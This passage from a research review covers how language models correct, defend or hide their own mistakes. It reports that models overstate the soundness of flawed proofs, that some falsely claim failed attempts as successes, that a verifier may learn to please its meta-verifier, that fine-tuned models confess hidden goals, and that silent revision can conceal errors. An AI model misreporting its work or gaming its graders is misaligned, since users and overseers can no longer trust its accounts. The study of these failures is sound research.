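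Some human motives for escalation have no direct counterpart in a model that is writing a single answer. The model has spent no money that changing course would waste, and it has no career or reputation to protect between one sentence and the next. People can improve their reputation by standing by a failing decision, even when it loses money. In three experiments with 3,888 participants, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, in *Staying the Course*, found that observers considered people who escalated more trustworthy and entrusted them with 29% more money.

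A model could still learn the behavior without having the motive. Its training text includes arguments by people who had reputations to protect, and developers often train chat models further on human ratings of their answers. If raters trust a consistent answer more than one that changes course, as Dorison and colleagues found with investors, this training would reward a model for standing by what it has said. None of these experiments tested that, but researchers could have people rate pairs of answers that reach the same correct conclusion, with only one openly retracting a mistake along the way. They could then train otherwise identical models on the ratings with and without those pairs.

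## Designing generation for honest self-correction

Some remedies that reduce escalation in people have counterparts in text generation. A developer can have a model review its work in a new session, delete the text from a mistake onward, or reward the model for admitting mistakes. Researchers have tested all three, some more thoroughly than others.

| What helps people | Counterpart in a text generator | Status |
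|---|---|---|
| A new decision maker | Review in a fresh session | Tested |
| A minimum target set in advance | A preset threshold for cutting the text back and restarting | Tested |
| Judging how people decide, not how things turn out | Rewards for sound reasoning | Used in training, effect not isolated |
| Making failure less threatening | A reward for admitting errors, separate from the reward for the answer | Admissions tested, link to threat only an analogy |
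| Telling people in advance that they will have to explain themselves | Telling a model before it writes that it will have to assess its own work | Analogy |

Even where a counterpart works, it may work for a different reason, because a model lacks some of the human motives for escalation.

### Review in a fresh session

In a fresh session, the model sees the finished text but not the conversation that produced it. Its weights, and therefore its stored knowledge, stay the same. Tsui's experiments suggest that a fresh session should help, because models corrected planted errors far more often when the errors were in a user's message than when they were in the model's own.

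*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the idea with Claude Opus 4.6. The model produced ten Python functions, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. For example, one function for counting business days treated Saturday as a working day. The model then reviewed each text three times under each of four conditions. In the table, recall is the share of planted errors that a review found, and precision is the share of its findings that matched a planted error. F1 combines the two.

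| Review | What the model saw | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The text only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session | The whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The original request and the text | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The conversation and the first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

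The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). Its lead over a single review in the same session could easily be chance (p = 0.26), and its lead over the fresh session with the request is borderline (p = 0.057). The first version of the paper claimed a clear advantage over all three, but that came from the first run, in which the fresh session scored 37.2%, compared with 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two runs.

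The comparison with a single review also depends on whether one excluded run is counted. Song excluded this same-session run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not be genuine model output. With that run included, the fresh session would have been significantly better than all three alternatives.

Language also complicates the comparison, because the model wrote its same-session reviews in Korean and its fresh-session reviews in English, and the scoring program compared both with Korean descriptions of the errors. The errors were also planted, so the original conversation may have contained no arguments for them. A fresh session should help most when the model has already argued for its mistake, but this experiment did not test that. Even in a fresh session, the model missed nearly three-quarters of the planted errors.

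The model also has the same habits in a new session. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving mathematical theorems, reports that its developers first used one model to write and check proofs in separate calls. The checker often missed subtle flaws, so they made the checking stage more independent. The paper gives no error rates for this early version, but this is what one would expect if the writer and the checker had the same gaps in knowledge.

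### Right answers with bad reasons

A reviewer may also approve bad reasoning because it leads to the right answer. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested this with 1,001 flawed solutions to math problems. They left a necessary fact out of the question, removed a step, shuffled the steps or had a model write a circular argument, but left the final answer unchanged. Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3 (no flaws).

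The models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems themselves. When both the reasoning and the answer were wrong, they marked down at least 97.4% of the solutions. When the reasoning was wrong but the answer was right, OpenAI's o1 marked down 25%, GPT-5 marked down 52%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, marked down 83%.

In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the task is to find the number of trucks. The circular solution says the number is "axiomatically mandated to be 20" without deriving it. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and supplied the missing equation itself. But the full marks had some basis, because the solution mentions that doubling the number for the cars "completes the set of 60".

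Part of the gap may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as a flaw. GPT-5.4 flagged the steps of one solution as out of order, called this "not ideal" and still gave the solution a 3, although the instructions treated wrong order as a serious error. People also had trouble with missing steps, grading those solutions at close to chance. But overall, the 195 people in the study, who worked only on the easier school problems, graded 74.5% of the flawed solutions correctly and solved 80.8% of the problems, a much smaller gap than for most of the models.

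To test whether the right answer influenced the grading, Sun and colleagues took solutions that had fooled four open models and raised the final number by one. The models then rejected 50% to 87% of them, as expected now that the answer was wrong. The researchers also left the text unchanged and replaced only the activations at the answer with those for the wrong number. The models changed their verdict in 52% to 86% of cases and more often rejected reasoning they had previously accepted or excused.

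A fresh review is therefore more likely to catch a wrong answer than a false reason for a right answer. Hiding the final answer from the reviewer might help, although a strong model can often work it out.

### Cutting back and restarting

A text generator's equivalent of a minimum target set in advance is a rule for when to abandon a line of reasoning. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TAAR, a system that applies such a rule. A "thinking trap" is an early wrong commitment that the model keeps building on, even when it later tries to check its work.

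The researchers first needed examples of traps:

1. They collected 6,000 pieces of reasoning from four models on difficult mathematics problems and split them into numbered segments at paragraph breaks.
2. Another model, which had the right answers, marked the first segment with a wrong commitment and any later segments that questioned or checked it. Two people reviewed 100 of its judgments and agreed with 93%.
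3. The researchers cut each piece of reasoning at several points after the trap, mostly at the later checks, and generated 36 continuations in total. The share that reached the right answer is the escape probability, p.
4. They trained a small model on 3,661 of these examples to predict the trap's position and p without seeing the right answer.

When a model solves a new problem, TAAR uses these predictions to decide what to do. If p is at least 0.6, it leaves the reasoning alone. If p is between 0.1 and 0.6, it deletes everything from the trap onwards and has the model continue from there. If p is 0.1 or lower, it also makes the sampling more random or adds an instruction to rethink the problem from scratch.

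The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics and science questions. The last column shows how many more tokens TAAR used than four ordinary attempts.

| Model | Four ordinary attempts | With TAAR | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.9% | 50.6% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 64.5% | 69.1% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.0% | 68.5% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.6% | 79.2% | 20% |

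TAAR helped the three smaller models but not the largest. Chen and colleagues suggest that a strong model's reasoning is often nearly right, so a restart can throw away useful work.

Finding the trap mattered more for the 4B model than for the 20B model. On the four question sets where the researchers also tried cutting at a fixed point, the 4B model averaged 54.0% without restarts, 52.7% to 54.1% with fixed cuts and 56.4% with TAAR. The 20B model improved from 71.5% without restarts to 73.9% with TAAR, and fixed cuts achieved roughly half of that improvement or more, averaging 72.6% to 73.1%.

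The system also lets researchers compare deleting a mistake with leaving it in the prefix. When the researchers cut the 20B model's reasoning at the trap, 17.5% of the new continuations reached the right answer. When they kept the trap and cut at one of the later checks, 6.7% did. The shares were 16.5% and 10.4% for the 8B model, and 13.9% and 9.5% for the 4B model.

This suggests that a mistake in the prefix makes recovery harder, but the comparison has the same selection problem as the earlier experiments with bad openings. The longer prefix keeps more of an attempt that had already gone wrong, including any other errors after the trap. Even with the trap removed, the models failed more than four times out of five, so most of the difficulty must come from something else, such as the problem itself.

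Chen and colleagues classify 89% of the models' failures as traps. That figure depends on a judge that had the right answer and looked for the earliest serious error, and most failed solutions contain a serious error. The researchers did not ask the models about these errors separately, so the 89% includes errors due to ignorance as well as any due to rationalization.

Restarting may work better than repairing a mistake locally. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that design algorithms. It reports that the agents often preferred a local repair even after a review had exposed a flaw. The paper doesn't measure how often this happened or whether restarting would have worked better.

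### Rewards for sound reasoning and admitted errors

Rewarding a model for its reasoning as well as its answer is like judging people on how they make a decision. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to train a model to write mathematical proofs. A second model, the verifier, scores each proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

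The proof writer also has to assess its own proof and predict the score. Before the researchers rewarded accurate self-assessment, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. If the response has the right format, the new reward is

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

where s′ is the score the model gives itself and m, between 0 and 1, measures whether the faults it lists are real and justify that score. If m is 1, the rewards are:

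| Proof | Model calls it sound | Model calls it fatally flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |

A model that has written a bad proof therefore gets a higher reward for admitting the flaw than for calling the proof sound. Fixing the proof raises the reward further, which removes any incentive to make mistakes in order to confess them. If the model assigns probability q to the proof being sound and 1 − q to it having a fatal flaw, calling it sound adds an expected 0.24q to the reward and calling it flawed adds 0.24(1 − q). Admitting a flaw gives the higher expected reward whenever q is below one half.

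The factor m keeps the model from inventing faults. Without it, a verifier could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and listing errors that aren't there. Shao and colleagues trained a third model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults exist. After they added its score to the verifier's training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier also measured this improvement, so some of it may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly.

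The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real faults in its proof. But the experiments don't include a version trained without the reward for self-assessment, so they don't show how much that reward contributed. They also don't test whether it matters that the model is told about the self-assessment before it starts writing. Lerner and Tetlock found that this timing matters for people.

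Rewarding sound reasoning also requires a grader that can recognize it. Sun and colleagues tested three process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution, and one other grading model. The graders caught only 42% to 68% of their flawed solutions with right answers. One possible cause is that developers often label a solution step in the training data by having a model continue from it many times and counting how many continuations reach the right answer. A strong model can recover from a bad step, so a bad step may get a good label.

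### Separate reports of failure

Rewarding a model for correct answers does not reliably teach it to admit when it is wrong. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model 20 times on a puzzle that involves combining four numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model had already learned to report failed attempts, but the reinforcement learning rewarded only correct solutions.

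Across the 20 runs, the model solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles and admitted 26% to 90% of its failures. In another test, the researchers kept the data and the random seed fixed but split each training batch differently, which changes only how the computer rounds numbers. The share of admitted failures still ranged from 19% to 85%. With so much variation, a single training run is weak evidence of whether a training method produces honest models.

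The researchers then added a penalty that kept the model close to its starting behavior on failed attempts. This roughly halved the variation between runs but also lowered the small model's success rate. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the share of failures that the model falsely claimed as successes from 27% to 14%, and the share that ended without comment from 21% to 2%. That model also solved slightly more puzzles.

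Developers can also reward models directly for admitting mistakes. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work in which OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer. The reward for an honest confession doesn't depend on how well the model did the task, and admitting a mistake doesn't lower the score for the answer. This is the closest counterpart to making failure less threatening. According to the paper, these confessions missed few cases of misbehavior. But in experiments with code, Feng and colleagues found that a direct reward works only if the model still admits some failures. Similarly, reinforcement learning can strengthen "Wait" only in a model that sometimes writes it.

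*Split Personality Training* takes the separation further by putting the honest reporter in a small set of added parameters. These parameters are off while the main model writes, so training the reporter cannot make the main model's answers worse.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes when asked about them. Afterwards, the model also tended to confess hidden goals that the researchers had given it in other tasks. The training examples included the mistakes themselves, so the method deliberately lowered the model's accuracy on similar questions. It also teaches the model to admit mistakes when asked, which is easier than retracting them unprompted.

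### Open retraction, silent revision and a log

A model that can revise its text, or that works in a hidden draft, doesn't have to show the reader its mistakes. Suppose such a model has drafted the wrong answer to the Brooklyn Bridge question, with the false date of 1893, and then finds the mistake. It could correct it in three ways:

| Method | What the reader sees | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
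| Open retraction | "No, the bridge only opened in 1893. Correction: it opened in 1883, before the Eiffel Tower in 1889, so the answer is yes." | The same text |
| Silent revision | "Yes. The bridge opened in 1883 and the tower in 1889." | Nothing |
| Revision with a log | "Yes. The bridge opened in 1883 and the tower in 1889." | "Changed the bridge's date from 1893 to 1883 and the answer from 'No' to 'Yes'." |

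An open retraction is best if the reader has already seen the mistake. Chatbots often display their words as they write them, so someone may have read the "No" and repeated it to a friend. If the word just changed on the screen, they might never notice.

If nobody has seen the mistake, silent revision is usually better for the reader. People often delete wrong sentences from their drafts, and nobody considers this dishonest. The revised answer is shorter and doesn't expose the reader to a false date. Most changes in a diffusion model's drafts, such as repairs to garbled wording, wouldn't interest the reader anyway.

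But silent revision can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Suppose the draft says "No" and then gives both dates correctly, so a careful reader can see that something is wrong. The model might remove the contradiction by changing "No" to "Yes", or by changing 1883 to 1893. The second revision leaves a consistent but false answer and removes the only clue to the mistake. Even a correct revision can hide the fact that the model switched between the two dates several times, which might have led a reader to check the final one.

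A log keeps the answer clean and preserves this information. It is especially useful when other people or programs have relied on an earlier version. For example, the second version of Song's *Cross-Context Review* lists the first version's errors, including two figures attributed to Tsui that do not appear in Tsui's paper. Someone who had already quoted those figures would not learn about the error from a silently corrected text.

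*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes Rethlas, a theorem-proving system that combines a log with fresh-session review. One agent writes a proof, and another reviews it in a fresh session and reports errors and gaps. This repeats until the reviewer finds none. The log records failed approaches, counterexamples and earlier reviews, and the system can add to it but not change existing entries. The finished proof can therefore leave out failed attempts, which remain in the log.

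Giving the reviewer the whole log could undo the benefit of the fresh session, because the log contains the reasoning that led to the mistake. A designer could instead give the reviewer only the current text and keep the log for the writing agent and human auditors.

The program should record what changed by comparing saved drafts, because the model may leave something out if it writes this part of the log. The reason for a change has to come from the model, and that reason may be a rationalization.

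### What a designer should measure

For open retractions, a designer can report the two measures that Yang and Jia use: recall, the share of wrong answers that the model retracts, and precision, the share of retractions that withdraw a wrong answer. A third measure is the false retraction rate, the share of right answers that the model retracts.

The third measure matters because precision depends on how many of the model's answers were wrong. After fine-tuning, the Llama model in Yang and Jia's experiment had a recall of 85% and a precision of 78% on the birthplace questions. About half of the test answers seem to have been wrong, which would mean the model also retracted about 24% of its right answers. With the same recall and the same 24% rate, a model that was right 90% of the time would have a precision of only 28%, so most of the answers it retracted would be correct.

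For models that revise silently, the designer should use saved drafts to take the same three measures. The first two are the number of wrong claims the model corrected and the number of right ones it spoiled. The third is the number of errors that remain, with cases where the model claims success counted separately from those where it ends without comment, as in the study by Feng and colleagues. Their results also suggest training the model several times and reporting the range.

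It is hardest to measure whether a model's stated reason for changing an answer is the real one. Suppose a user asks "Are you sure?", and the model changes "No" to "Yes", explaining that it has rechecked the bridge's date. A researcher can return to the point before the change and remove the user's question. If the model now keeps its "No", the user's doubt contributed to the change, and the explanation omitted it. The researcher can also leave the question in and block the model from recalling the date. If the answer still changes, recalling the date was not necessary for the change.

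The experiment in which Sun and colleagues replaced the activations for the final answer works similarly. The models' judgments of the written steps changed even though the steps stayed the same. The models' original explanations had therefore left out the answer's influence.

Such tests can mislead, because altering the text may change how the network processes everything after it, as Kang and colleagues found with arithmetic. The model may also change its answer for two reasons, either of which would have been enough. If both the user's doubt and the correct date would have led the model to say "Yes", removing only one makes no difference, so the researcher also has to remove both at once.
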